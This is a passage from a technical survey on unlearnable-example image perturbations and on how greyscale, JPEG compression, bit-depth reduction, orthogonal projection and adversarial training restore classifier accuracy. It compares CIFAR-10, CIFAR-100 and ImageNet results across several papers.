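The weights reflect how bright each colour looks to people. The trainer copies the result into all three channels, because the network still expects a colour image. Suppose that a perturbation adds 8 levels to red, subtracts 8 from green and adds 8 to blue. The grey value then changes by 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 8 + 0.114 × 8, or about −1.4. Other combinations of signs lose less:

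| Change in red, green and blue | Change in grey |
|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8 | −1.4 |
| −8, +8, +8 | +3.2 |
| +8, +8, −8 | +6.2 |
| +8, +8, +8 | +8.0 |

Reversing all three signs reverses the sign of the result. Greyscale therefore leaves some of these perturbations almost at full size, so the arithmetic alone does not explain why accuracy recovers so well. The way photographs look probably explains the rest. Their overall brightness varies by far more than 8 levels, so a slight increase in brightness is weak evidence of a picture's class. But the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, so an extra gap of 16 levels between two channels is easier to detect.

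A later experiment supports this explanation. In 2023, Liu and colleagues extended the greyscale idea to other transformations and to 12 kinds of perturbation, calling the method Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS). In one test on EM images, they copied a single colour channel into all three, which removes the differences between channels but leaves the copied channel's perturbation intact. Accuracy still rose from 21.05% to 86.60% with red, 86.73% with green and 87.91% with blue, compared with 93.01% for the weighted sum. The network had evidently relied mainly on the differences between channels.

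Greyscale does not undo every perturbation. In *Going Grayscale*, TAP kept accuracy low with or without greyscale. Greyscale also failed on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with class-wise EM perturbations and an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual limit. It raised accuracy only from 4.88% to 8.52%, compared with 58.18% for grey versions of the unaltered images. A strong class-wise pattern may still be easy to learn without colour.

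The ImageNet test used class-wise perturbations because of an error in the published EM code. After correcting it, the researchers could not get sample-wise perturbations to converge for 100 classes. The computation converged for 10 classes, but the perturbations had little effect. Perturbations computed for enlarged CIFAR-10 images still looked like tints, so image size does not explain the difference in appearance between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet perturbations.

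### Why some perturbations are smooth and others fine-grained

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A tint has a low spatial frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has a high one. Liu and colleagues noticed that a perturbation's spatial frequency depends on how long the protector has trained the surrogate.

EM, REM, NTGA, DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen use a surrogate at an early stage of training, and their perturbations are smooth in space but differ between colour channels. ShortcutGen trains a network to generate its perturbations. TAP, TensorClog (TC), hypocritical perturbations (HYPO) and self-ensemble protection (SEP) use a fully trained surrogate and produce fine-grained perturbations. TC is designed to make the training gradients vanish, HYPO lowers the loss as EM does, and SEP combines several saved copies of the surrogate.

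Liu and colleagues explain this by the frequency principle, a 2019 observation that networks tend to fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. A barely trained surrogate would then respond only to smooth patterns, so adjusting an image to change the surrogate's loss would produce a smooth perturbation. A fully trained surrogate also responds to fine detail.

The principle makes this observation plausible but does not imply it. The principle concerns how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, whereas spatial frequency concerns how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. For example, a linear classifier can detect a fine checkerboard by adding up the light squares and subtracting the dark ones, even though its output is a linear function of its input and therefore as smooth as any non-constant function can be.

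To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on a surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes over the data. They tried both minimising and maximising the loss, each with an L∞ and an L2 budget. The perturbations looked finer the longer the surrogate had trained, though the researchers judged this by eye and did not measure the frequencies. EM and TAP differ in both the training stage and the loss, so comparing them alone could not have shown which difference matters.

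HYPO lowers the loss as EM does, but it uses a surrogate already trained on ordinary images. Greyscale removed nearly all of EM's effect, but with greyscale, accuracy on HYPO images fell from 71.54% to 61.86%.

Perturbations from fully trained surrogates also appear to share features. Liu and colleagues tested each network on images perturbed by the other methods. The network trained on HYPO images correctly classified 73.06% of clean images and 71.55% of EM images, but only 1.59% of TAP images and 0.56% of SEP images. TAP images are adversarial examples, but they don't mislead every network this badly. The network trained on TC images, which had learned almost normally because TC is weak at this budget, correctly classified 61.57% of TAP images.

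The HYPO result fits the idea that TAP perturbations are real features with the wrong label. If HYPO adds faint ship features to ships, a network trained on its images would learn to rely on faint features, so it would classify a TAP ship with faint frog features as a frog.

A perturbation's frequency depends on the network used to generate it as well as on the training stage. *Going Grayscale* ran the EM procedure on a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutional filters, and obtained perturbations with a lot of spatial detail. These perturbations lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 21.55% but hardly affected another perceptron, which reached 47.50% compared with 48.66% on clean data. The paper leaves the cause open but suggests that tints suit convolutional networks. A convolutional filter combines all three channels and works the same way at every position, so it can easily detect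 a tint that covers the whole image.

When both kinds of cue are available, a network seems to learn the smooth one. Liu and colleagues added both EM and TAP perturbations to the same images, trained a network on them, and tested it on each perturbation separately. Accuracy quickly became high with EM perturbations but not with TAP perturbations. This fits the frequency account, although EM and TAP also differ in other ways.

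Methods without a surrogate can produce perturbations of any frequency. LSP's patches are smooth, like EM's perturbations, while AR's textures are fine-grained, like TAP's. Liu and colleagues treat OPS as an extreme case of high frequency, since a single black pixel in a pale sky is as abrupt as a change in an image can be. But a single altered pixel contains low frequencies as well as high ones, which affects what remains of it after JPEG compression.

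### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG first separates brightness from colour. It converts the red, green and blue values into a luminance channel, calculated with the greyscale formula, and two chrominance channels, which record how much bluer or redder a pixel is than its grey value. By default, the widely used JPEG library libjpeg then halves the width and height of the chrominance channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly.

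The next step divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and describes every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. After subtracting 128 from each value, JPEG calculates the strength of each pattern with the discrete cosine transform:

$$S_{vu}=\tfrac14\,C_u C_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $s_{yx}$ is the value in row $y$ and column $x$, $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies from 0 to 7, and $C$ is $1/\sqrt2$ for frequency 0 and 1 otherwise. The results are called coefficients. $S_{00}$ is eight times the block's average, and $S_{77}$ measures the finest checkerboard-like detail.

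JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size $Q_{vu}$ and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image, the decoder multiplies by the step size again and reverses the transform:

$$\hat S_{vu}=Q_{vu}\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right)$$

A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero, and its wave pattern disappears. The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) includes example tables of step sizes based on experiments with human vision. The steps are generally larger for fine detail than for broad changes.

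The quality setting scales these tables, usually by the rule in Debian's copy of the libjpeg source file *jcparam.c*. At quality 10, which Liu and colleagues used for ISS, this rule multiplies every step by 5 and caps the result at 255. The luminance steps then run from 50 to 255, with 80 for the block average, and the chrominance steps run from 85 to 255.

### Fine patterns and flat shifts

A perturbation of at most 8 levels per pixel cannot change any coefficient by more than 64, because the transform preserves the L2 norm of a block, and changing all 64 pixels by 8 levels gives a norm of √(64 × 8²) = 64. For 45 of the 64 luminance coefficients, the step at quality 10 is at least 130, so the largest possible change is less than half a step. On a plain background, where the image's own coefficients for detail are zero, JPEG removes these parts of the perturbation completely.

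The effect on the remaining 19 coefficients depends on the pattern. The table shows three changes to the luminance of an otherwise plain 8×8 block:

| Change | Largest coefficient | Its step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of +8 and −8 | 53 | 255 | Disappears |
| Left half +8, right half −8 | 58 | 55 | Becomes a smooth gradient |
| All pixels +8 | 64 | 80 | Usually becomes +10, otherwise disappears |

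The effect of the flat shift varies between blocks because rounding also depends on the original brightness. With a step of 80, a plain block can only have brightness values that are 10 levels apart, such as 98, 108, 118 and 128. A block with a brightness of 100 is rounded to 98, but if it is shifted to 108 it stays there, so the shift grows from 8 levels to 10. Blocks at 124 and 132 both become 128, so the shift disappears. Across blocks of all brightnesses, the shift remains in eight cases out of ten, and its average size is still 8 levels when the other two are counted as zero.

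A fine pattern can survive rounding in a detailed picture. If one of the image's own coefficients is already close to a rounding boundary, a small perturbation can push it over. Rounding therefore makes the pattern an unreliable cue in such places but doesn't always erase it.

The colour steps help explain why JPEG also works against EM. The tint (+8, −8, +8) changes the two chrominance values by about 5.3 and 6.7 levels. If the tint is uniform, the corresponding coefficients change by about 42 and 54, compared with a step of 85. Rounding then preserves the blue-difference change in about half of the blocks and the red-difference change in about five out of eight, and enlarges the changes it preserves to nearly 11 levels. At half resolution, each chrominance channel of a CIFAR-10 image has only four blocks, so the network has few values over which to average out the rounding errors. JPEG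 weakens such a tint, whereas greyscale removes all colour differences.

The step size also matters in practice. At quality 90, the luminance steps run from 2 to 24, so much of a perturbation of 8 levels can survive compression. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on TAP images was 8.17% without compression, 11.97% at quality 90, and 83.87% at quality 10.

### A single altered pixel

OPS changes a pixel by much more than 8 levels, but it changes only one pixel. The pale sky pixel in the invented ship example, with colour values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, has a luminance of about 199. Turning it black changes the coefficients in its block by only about 25 on average, and none by more than 48, because the change is spread over all 64 wave patterns.

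If the black pixel is in the fourth row and fourth column of a block and the rest of the block is plain sky, only two coefficients exceed half their step. One is 33 with a step of 50, and the other is 43 with a step of 80, so rounding raises them to 50 and 80. After decompression, the black pixel becomes a faint smudge, with the four central pixels of the block each about 25 levels darker than the sky.

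The pixel's position within the block matters. A black pixel in the corner affects the broad wave patterns more strongly, and seven coefficients survive. That pixel ends up about 90 levels darker than the sky, less than half of the original change. JPEG therefore does not always erase an OPS pixel, but it turns an abrupt dot into a softer patch that looks more like ordinary image content.

### Reducing the bit depth

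The third ISS operation, bit-depth reduction, rounds each colour value directly. Xu and colleagues write a value $v$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute

$$v' = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^b-1)\,v\big)}{2^b-1}$$

where $b$ is the number of bits. With 2 bits, which Liu and colleagues used, this leaves four values: 0, 85, 170 and 255 on the usual scale. Colour values of 100 and 108 both become 85, so a change of 8 disappears. But 120 becomes 85 and 128 becomes 170, so there the same change grows more than tenfold. If colour values are evenly spread, about one value in eleven crosses a boundary in this way.

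A network can combine evidence from thousands of colour values, so this rounding weakens a tint less than one might expect. In *Going Grayscale*, networks trained on 2-bit images with EM perturbations reached 41.65% accuracy, far less than those trained on grey images.

Bit-depth reduction is also poorly suited to OPS, because it leaves colour values of 0 and 255 unchanged, and OPS already uses only those values. Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast at test time for one method that makes adversarial examples by altering few pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7% to 10% with 4 bits per colour value and 85% to 88% with median smoothing. An isolated black pixel is rarely the median of its neighbourhood, so smoothing replaces it with a colour close to that of its neighbours.

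### Does the cue disappear?

Liu and colleagues checked whether squeezing removes the cue that a network has learned. They trained networks on protected images without squeezing, then tested them on perturbed images with and without squeezing. Across the 12 methods, accuracy was between 93.79% and 100% without squeezing and between 10.06% and 25.39% with it. For EM it fell from 99.85% to 11.89%, and for OPS from 99.83% to 12.61%. A network that relied almost entirely on the perturbation would score about this badly without it.

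But squeezing also changes the pictures, and these networks had never seen squeezed images during training, which seems to have lowered their accuracy. The network trained on TC images classified 87.86% of clean images correctly, so it could recognise most objects without a perturbation. If squeezing had only removed the perturbation, accuracy on squeezed perturbed images should have been near that level, but it was 24.16%. The HYPO network likewise scored 73.06% on clean images and 16.68% on squeezed perturbed ones.

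Some of the drop for the other methods could therefore come from the loss of colour or detail. Testing the same networks on squeezed clean images would help separate the two effects, though only for networks that had learned enough image content. Training a network on squeezed images and testing it on ordinary photographs is a better test of whether the shortcut is gone, because the network can adapt to the compression while it learns.

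## How much accuracy does shortcut squeezing restore, and at what cost?

On CIFAR-10, squeezing restores most of the lost accuracy if the transformation suits the perturbation. Liu and colleagues applied each of 12 protection methods to the whole training set, transformed the protected images, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result for 60 epochs. They then tested it on clean, untransformed images. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for five of the methods, with JPEG at quality 10.

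| Training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG | Greyscale and JPEG | Median filter | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 | 83.79 | 85.94 | 84.99 |
| EM | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 | 21.70 | 84.80 |
| TAP | 8.17 | 9.11 | 83.87 | 81.94 | 32.75 | 83.31 |
| LSP | 19.07 | 82.47 | 83.01 | 79.05 | 29.85 | 84.59 |
| AR | 13.28 | 34.04 | 85.15 | 82.81 | 70.96 | 83.17 |
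| OPS | 36.55 | 42.44 | 82.53 | 79.10 | 85.16 | 14.41 |

Greyscale raised accuracy on EM images to 93.01%, slightly above the 92.41% for grey versions of unaltered images. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so greyscale seems to have removed the EM shortcut completely. Greyscale barely helped on TAP images (9.11%), whose fine pattern doesn't depend on colour, while JPEG raised accuracy on them to 83.87%. The median filter didn't help on EM images but raised accuracy on OPS images to 85.16%, less than a percentage point below its result on unaltered images.

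JPEG's accuracy depends least on which method made the dataset unlearnable. It ranged from 69.49% to 85.45% across all 12 methods and fell below 79% only for NTGA. Greyscale followed by JPEG gave between 69.86% and 83.09%, but JPEG alone did better on eight of the 12. JPEG averages 82.02% and the combination 80.72%. The paper's abstract gives an average of 81.73%, which matches neither. Choosing the better of greyscale and JPEG for each method would give an average of 85.78%.

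Bit-depth reduction, the third ISS operation, was never the best choice. With 2 bits per colour value, it reached only 45.99% accuracy on TAP images and 31.54% on AR images, although Liu and colleagues recommend it alongside JPEG for fine-grained perturbations.

### What squeezing costs on clean images

Most of the accuracy still missing after JPEG compression is due to the compression itself. A network trained on compressed TAP images scored 10.8 points lower than one trained normally on clean, uncompressed images. Compressing clean images lowers accuracy by 9.3 points, so what remains of the shortcut accounts for about 1.5 points of the gap.

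The cost varies widely between datasets. Liu and colleagues also trained on unaltered images from CIFAR-100 and from an ImageNet subset, which contained a fifth of the training photographs in the first 100 classes:

| Unaltered training images | No transformation | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.44 | 71.79 | 57.79 |
| ImageNet subset | 62.04 | 58.24 | 58.20 |

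On CIFAR-100, compressing clean training images with JPEG lowers the network's accuracy by almost 20 points, or a quarter, to 57.79%. JPEG does remove the shortcuts well, since training on compressed protected images gives similar accuracy, between 53.49% and 58.94%, for seven of the eight protection methods tested. For EM, greyscale works better than JPEG, giving 67.46% accuracy.

The eighth CIFAR-100 result, 83.77% for TAP with JPEG, cannot be right. It is higher than the accuracy of ordinary training on clean CIFAR-100 and very close to the CIFAR-10 figure for TAP, so it may have come from the wrong dataset.

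Image size probably explains why JPEG compression lowers accuracy so little on ImageNet. JPEG divides the brightness data of a CIFAR image into only 16 blocks of 8×8 pixels, but that of a 224×224 photograph into 784. Losing the detail within each block therefore removes much more of the object from the smaller image.

A mismatch between compressed training images and sharp test images might also lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues checked this by compressing the test images too, and accuracy fell further, from 85.38% to 79.56% for unprotected training images and by 2.4 to 10 points for the 12 protection methods. The paper considers results with and without test compression similar in most cases, which understates the difference for JPEG. The network evidently benefits from sharp test images even though it never trained on any, so the lost accuracy comes from the detail missing during training.

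JPEG compression can also lower accuracy. TC barely protects images at the usual perturbation budget, and a network trained on TC images reached 88.70% without a countermeasure but 85.29% with JPEG. The same happens when the trainer has enough clean images. When 80% of CIFAR-10 was protected and the rest was clean, JPEG gave lower accuracy than no countermeasure for all 11 methods that Liu and colleagues tested this way.

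On CIFAR-10, training with image shortcut squeezing (ISS) took about a seventh as long as adversarial training. Part of the difference is that adversarial training ran for 100 passes through the data, while the other networks ran for 60. With equal numbers of passes, ISS would take about a quarter as long. The two approaches gave similar accuracy except on OPS images, where adversarial training failed.

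### Milder compression

A trainer can reduce the cost by choosing a higher JPEG quality, but some shortcuts then survive. Liu and colleagues tested five settings on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Quality 10 | Quality 30 | Quality 50 | Quality 70 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.38 | 89.49 | 90.80 | 91.85 | 93.06 |
| TAP | 83.87 | 84.82 | 77.98 | 57.45 | 11.97 |
| AR | 85.15 | 89.17 | 86.11 | 80.01 | 54.41 |
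| EM | 81.50 | 70.48 | 54.22 | 42.23 | 21.98 |
| OPS | 82.53 | 79.01 | 68.58 | 59.81 | 53.02 |
| LSP | 78.69 | 42.11 | 33.99 | 29.19 | 26.66 |

The paper's text concludes that milder settings give worse results, but its own numbers show exceptions. Quality 30 beat quality 10 for TAP, AR, SEP and HYPO, all of which use fine-grained perturbations. For AR, it brought accuracy to within half a point of clean training at the same quality. The smooth perturbations of EM and LSP need the strongest compression. LSP images lose most of their protection at quality 10 and keep most of it at quality 30. (The LSP figure for quality 10 is about four points lower here than in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

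*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* repeated the test at nine quality settings and found the same pattern. Accuracy on LSP images was 79.34% at quality 10, 54.04% at quality 20 and 40.20% at quality 30. Accuracy on AR images peaked at quality 30, at 87.64%, nearly the same as the 87.67% for clean images.

With PIL, the paper's own method, greyscale restored accuracy to only 17.01%, and mild JPEG compression (quality 90) to only 35.26%. Compression at quality 10 raised it to 76.71%, compared with 83.90% for unaltered images. The paper describes PIL and LSP as strongly robust to JPEG, but this is true only when the compression is mild.

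### Do other researchers get the same results?

At least three other groups have tested greyscale and JPEG on the same kinds of perturbation. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of nine protection methods for classifiers. It used 200 passes over the training data according to the paper's text, although one settings table gives 50 as the default. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* used 100 passes. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 80 and averaged three runs. All three started with a learning rate of 0.1, four times that of Liu and colleagues.

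The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, first with greyscale and then with JPEG.

| Perturbation | Liu and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 93.01 / 81.50 | 92.03 / 80.72 | 89.15 / 80.94 | 89.09 / 78.91 |
| REM | 92.84 / 82.28 | 92.27 / 85.44 | 69.35 / 82.79 | 66.16 / 80.99 |
| TAP | 9.11 / 83.87 | 11.01 / 84.08 | 19.38 / 83.14 | 20.99 / 81.32 |
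| LSP | 82.47 / 83.01 | 64.70 / 80.14 | 82.79 / 79.34 | 67.83 / 79.50 |
| AR | 34.04 / 85.15 | 35.17 / 84.75 | 38.38 / 83.35 | 38.87 / 81.33 |
| OPS | 42.44 / 82.53 | 19.88 / 78.48 | – | 27.33 / 80.87 |

The JPEG results agree to within five points for every perturbation, despite the different training settings. Published results on how well OPS works without any countermeasure agree much less closely.

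Greyscale is less predictable. It consistently undoes EM and fails against TAP, but the results for REM differ by 27 points. For LSP, perturbation size may explain some of the variation. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* and Liu and colleagues both used an L2 budget of 1 and got almost the same accuracy, while Qin and colleagues allowed 1.3 and got accuracy 18 points lower.

Liu and colleagues report two conflicting accuracies for greyscale on AR, 34.04% in their main comparison and 69.37% in another table. The three other groups that repeated the experiment measured between 35% and 39%, which supports the lower figure.

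JPEG also works against methods published after ISS. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* tested 12 existing methods, including GUE and two others from 2024, and JPEG restored accuracy to between 78.91% and 81.58% for 11 of them. The results for VGG-19, another convolutional network, were similar.

CUDA was the exception, with only 43.31% accuracy after JPEG compression. It blurs every image of a class with the same small convolution filter and has no fixed limit on the size of its changes. When *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* limited CUDA's changes to 8/255, a network trained on the images reached 87.45% accuracy without any countermeasure. CUDA's resistance to JPEG therefore seems to depend on making much larger changes than the other methods are allowed.

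Adversarial training, the usual alternative, gives less consistent results than JPEG. For REM images, Liu and colleagues measured 82.99% accuracy, Qin and colleagues 77.46%, and Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgePure*, 85.47%, but *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports only 59.12%. A protector who cites a low figure may be relying on one implementation of adversarial training.

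The network's architecture makes little difference as long as it is convolutional. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with JPEG compression, four other convolutional networks reached between 75.87% and 85.62% accuracy on every perturbation except NTGA. A vision transformer reached only 53.00% to 62.93%. The paper does not give the transformer's accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much of that shortfall is due to the perturbations.

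### Stronger perturbations

Doubling the L∞ budget to 16/255 does not help every poisoning method resist JPEG compression. With JPEG, Liu and colleagues still got 84.19% accuracy on TAP images, but only 63.44% on EM images. This is plausible given how JPEG rounds colour coefficients. Rounding often removes a uniform tint of (+8, −8, +8), which changes the coefficients by less than one rounding step of 85. A tint twice as strong changes them by about 85 and 107, and rounding almost always leaves at least one full step of that change.

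Qin and colleagues found a similar weakness, with 55.96% accuracy on the stronger EM images after JPEG and 76.76% after greyscale. But an appendix to the ISS paper reports 84.32% and 80.60% for what appears to be the same test. The stronger EM perturbation may be easier to undo than the main results suggest, or the two tests may have used different versions of it.

Two other entries in Liu and colleagues' table of stronger perturbations look like copying errors. The table lists LSP with an L2 budget of 2, but all seven accuracy values are identical to those for a budget of 1. Doubling the budget should have made a clear difference, because Qin and colleagues found that raising the LSP budget from 1.3 to 1.74 reduced accuracy after JPEG from 80.14% to 42.83%. The table also gives 88.65% for JPEG on unaltered images, whereas the main comparison gives 85.38% for JPEG and 88.65% for bit-depth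 reduction.

### Digits and larger photographs

How well a transformation works can depend on the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Qin and colleagues got between 84.06% and 92.46% accuracy with JPEG on images protected by EM, REM, LSP and AR, compared with 96.03% for clean training. Greyscale undoes EM almost completely on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it reached 65.66% on EM images and less than 20% on images protected by the other three methods.

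Squeezing falls furthest short on larger photographs. Three groups tested it with ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell gives accuracy without a countermeasure, then with greyscale, then with JPEG.

| Perturbation | Liu and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.04 / 58.24 / 58.20 | 72.44 / – / – | – |
| EM | 31.52 / 49.78 / 49.88 | 2.94 / 12.20 / 31.73 | 2.80 / 41.72 / 41.12 |
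| REM | 11.12 / 44.70 / 18.16 | 3.66 / 3.95 / 40.98 | 20.93 / 41.55 / 24.23 |
| LSP | 26.32 / 31.42 / 30.78 | 38.52 / 25.18 / 36.83 | 19.39 / 50.17 / 52.35 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, neither transformation raised accuracy on LSP much above 31%, and accuracy on REM recovered to 44.70% at best. JPEG compression lowers accuracy on clean photographs of this size by less than four points, so the surviving shortcut causes most of the loss here. On CIFAR-100, the compression itself caused most of the loss.

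The LSP patches may survive JPEG compression because of their size. Qin and colleagues made them 32 pixels wide on ImageNet, so each patch covers roughly 16 JPEG blocks and shifts the brightness or colour of whole blocks. JPEG is poor at removing these flat shifts. Shrinking the photographs before compressing them would make the patches smaller relative to the blocks, but none of these experiments tested this.

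The three groups disagree about which transformation works better. For REM, Liu and colleagues and *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* found that greyscale worked much better than JPEG. Qin and colleagues found the opposite, with greyscale leaving accuracy at 3.95%. The strength of the original protection varied just as much, since EM reduced accuracy to about 3% in two experiments but only to 31.52% in the third. The ImageNet results therefore support the general finding that squeezing recovers less accuracy on larger photographs, but they are a poor guide to how much protection a particular method will lose.

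### Choosing a transformation without clean test images

All these accuracies were measured on clean test images with correct labels. Someone training a model in practice may have only the scraped images, and validating on some of them could lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose the images carry TAP perturbations and the trainer compares greyscale with JPEG compression. Greyscale leaves the shortcut in place, so the network would probably score close to 100% on grey validation images. With JPEG compression, the network has to recognise the objects and would score lower. The trainer would then choose greyscale for its higher validation accuracy and end up with a classifier with about 9% accuracy.

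A trainer who suspects a dataset is protected could treat near-perfect validation accuracy as a warning. This is easy on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 trained on clean images reaches about 95%, but on an unfamiliar dataset the trainer wouldn't know what accuracy to expect. Lower accuracy after compression could mean that the shortcut is gone, or only that the images have lost useful detail.

A trainer who always uses JPEG at quality 10 does not have to choose between JPEG and greyscale. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is on average less than four points lower than if the trainer always chose the better of the two, but the loss is more than ten points for EM, REM and DeepConfuse. If the images are unprotected, JPEG lowers accuracy by nine points with no benefit. It is also a risky default for larger photographs, where accuracy on REM was only 18.16%.

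Knowing the protection method may not be enough to choose the best transformation. Greyscale worked better than JPEG against EM when the whole of CIFAR-10 was protected. But when Liu and colleagues protected only the automobiles, greyscale raised the share of automobiles recognised from 0.10% to 48.60%, while JPEG raised it to 94.30%. They suggest identifying the perturbation automatically and applying a matching transformation, but leave this to future work.

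A small set of clean, labelled images would solve much of the problem. With 200 images, a measured accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the trainer could easily tell a network that reaches 84% from one that reaches 9%. Choosing between JPEG qualities 10 and 30 for TAP would take thousands of images, but the wrong choice would lower accuracy by only one point.

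## What can a trainer do when fixed transformations fail?

Greyscale and JPEG compression make the same changes to every dataset, so a trainer who picks the wrong one leaves the shortcut in place. The trainer can instead work out what to remove by examining the protected images, or the network during training.

### Projecting out a linear cue

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues exploit a weakness of class-wise perturbations. If every image of a ship carries the same pattern, a linear classifier trained on the protected images learns weights that resemble the pattern. The trainer can then remove the pattern without having seen any of the original images.

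For CIFAR-10, the classifier has a weight matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows, one for each colour value, and ten columns, one for each class. The trainer fits it for only 20 passes, because longer fitting often made the result worse. A QR decomposition then turns the ten columns into ten directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, which form the matrix $Q$. The trainer replaces every image $x$ with

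$$x_r=(I-QQ^{\top})\,x$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. $Q^{\top}x$ measures how much of each direction the image contains, and subtracting $QQ^{\top}x$ removes exactly that much.

Suppose images have only two colour values, and the protector adds $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$ to every ship and subtracts it from every frog. A picture with values (2, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.8) if its label is "ship" and (1.4, 0.2) if its label is "frog". The linear classifier finds the direction $q$. The ship version contains 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3 units of $q$, and removing them gives (2.6, 1.8) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The frog version contains one unit and the original picture contains two, and removing those also gives (0.8, −0.6) in both cases. The projection therefore removes the whole cue, but it also removes anything the original picture had in that direction.

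The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with adversarial training for comparison.

| Training images | Standard training | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.37 | 90.16 | 87.16 |
| EM, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | 85.56 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 87.99 | 86.18 |
| OPS | 15.35 | 87.94 | 11.77 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 82.21 | 84.85 |
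| EM, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 | 85.64 |
| REM | 26.86 | 25.83 | 87.07 |
| TAP | 7.96 | 14.74 | 85.32 |
| AR | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.09 |

The projection works almost perfectly when all images of a class have the same or nearly the same pattern, as in LSP. OPS is an easy case because the classifier puts most of its weight on the altered pixels.

With AR, the perturbations within a class largely cancel out on average, as in the four-pixel strips that were exact opposites, so a linear classifier can't use them and learns image content instead. It fitted 53.97% of the AR images and 53.94% of the unaltered ones, and its weights looked much the same for both. Projecting those weights away removes a little of the image content and leaves the perturbation's texture. TAP images are only slightly easier to fit, at 62.40%.

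Projection can fail even when a linear classifier separates the protected images. The classifier fitted 100% of the sample-wise EM images, but accuracy after projection was only 65.17%. Ten directions are enough to tell the classes apart, but perturbations that differ between images probably have other components that the network can still use after projection.

A cruder method is to subtract each class's average image from the images in that class, since the shared pattern is visible in the average. This left accuracy at 13.05% for LSP and 12.62% for OPS. The subtraction depends on the label, so it gives each class a new pattern, and the trainer cannot repeat it on test images whose class is unknown. The projection does not depend on the label, because it applies the same matrix to every image.

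With more classes, the projection removes more directions. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, it cut accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%, although it removed only 100 of 3,072 dimensions. Those 100 are the most useful to a linear classifier, and in unaltered images they consist of real content.

### Why adversarial training limits the harm

Adversarial training does not need the perturbation to be linear. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave a general argument for it. Let $\delta$ be the protector's change to an image $x$ and $v$ the trainer's, both no larger than $\epsilon$. For any classifier $f$,

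$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta+v),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the average loss on the original images, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training lowers. The inequality holds because the changes the trainer considers include $v=-\delta$, which restores the original image, and the worst change gives a loss at least as high as that one. So if the network has a low average loss on the worst versions of the protected images, it also has a low average loss on the originals.

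The argument holds only if the trainer's limit is at least as large as the protector's change, measured the same way. It therefore does not cover OPS when the trainer's limit is 8/255. The inequality also does not guarantee that its right side will become small.

Tao and colleagues use a simple model to show what a network loses under adversarial training. Each example has one strong feature, with an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak features with averages of +0.01 or −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 92.1% of the time. If the protector shifts each weak feature by 0.02, so that it points to the wrong class, a classifier fitted to the altered data is right only 50% of the time on unaltered data. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 makes every weak feature unreliable, because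 the trainer can reverse the sign of its average. The classifier then uses only the strong feature and is right 84.1% of the time.

Adversarial training on the unaltered data also gives 84.1% in this model, because it makes the weak features equally unreliable in that data. The remaining loss of accuracy therefore comes from adversarial training itself. Experiments show a very similar pattern. A ResNet-18 reached 94.62% with normal training on clean CIFAR-10 and 85.18% with adversarial training on the same images. On six protected versions of the dataset, adversarial training gave between 82.84% and 86.74%. Adding random noise of the same size instead of the worst-case change hardly helped, so searching for the worst change matters. A gentler variant called FAT reached 87.43% on clean images and between 84.22% and 88.98% on the protected ones.

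A trainer can often use a smaller limit than the theory requires. When the protector's budget was L2 = 0.5, the trainer's best limit was about 0.4 for class-wise perturbations computed on a surrogate, 0.25 for sample-wise ones, and 0.1 for class-wise random noise. A smaller limit also damages the image content less.

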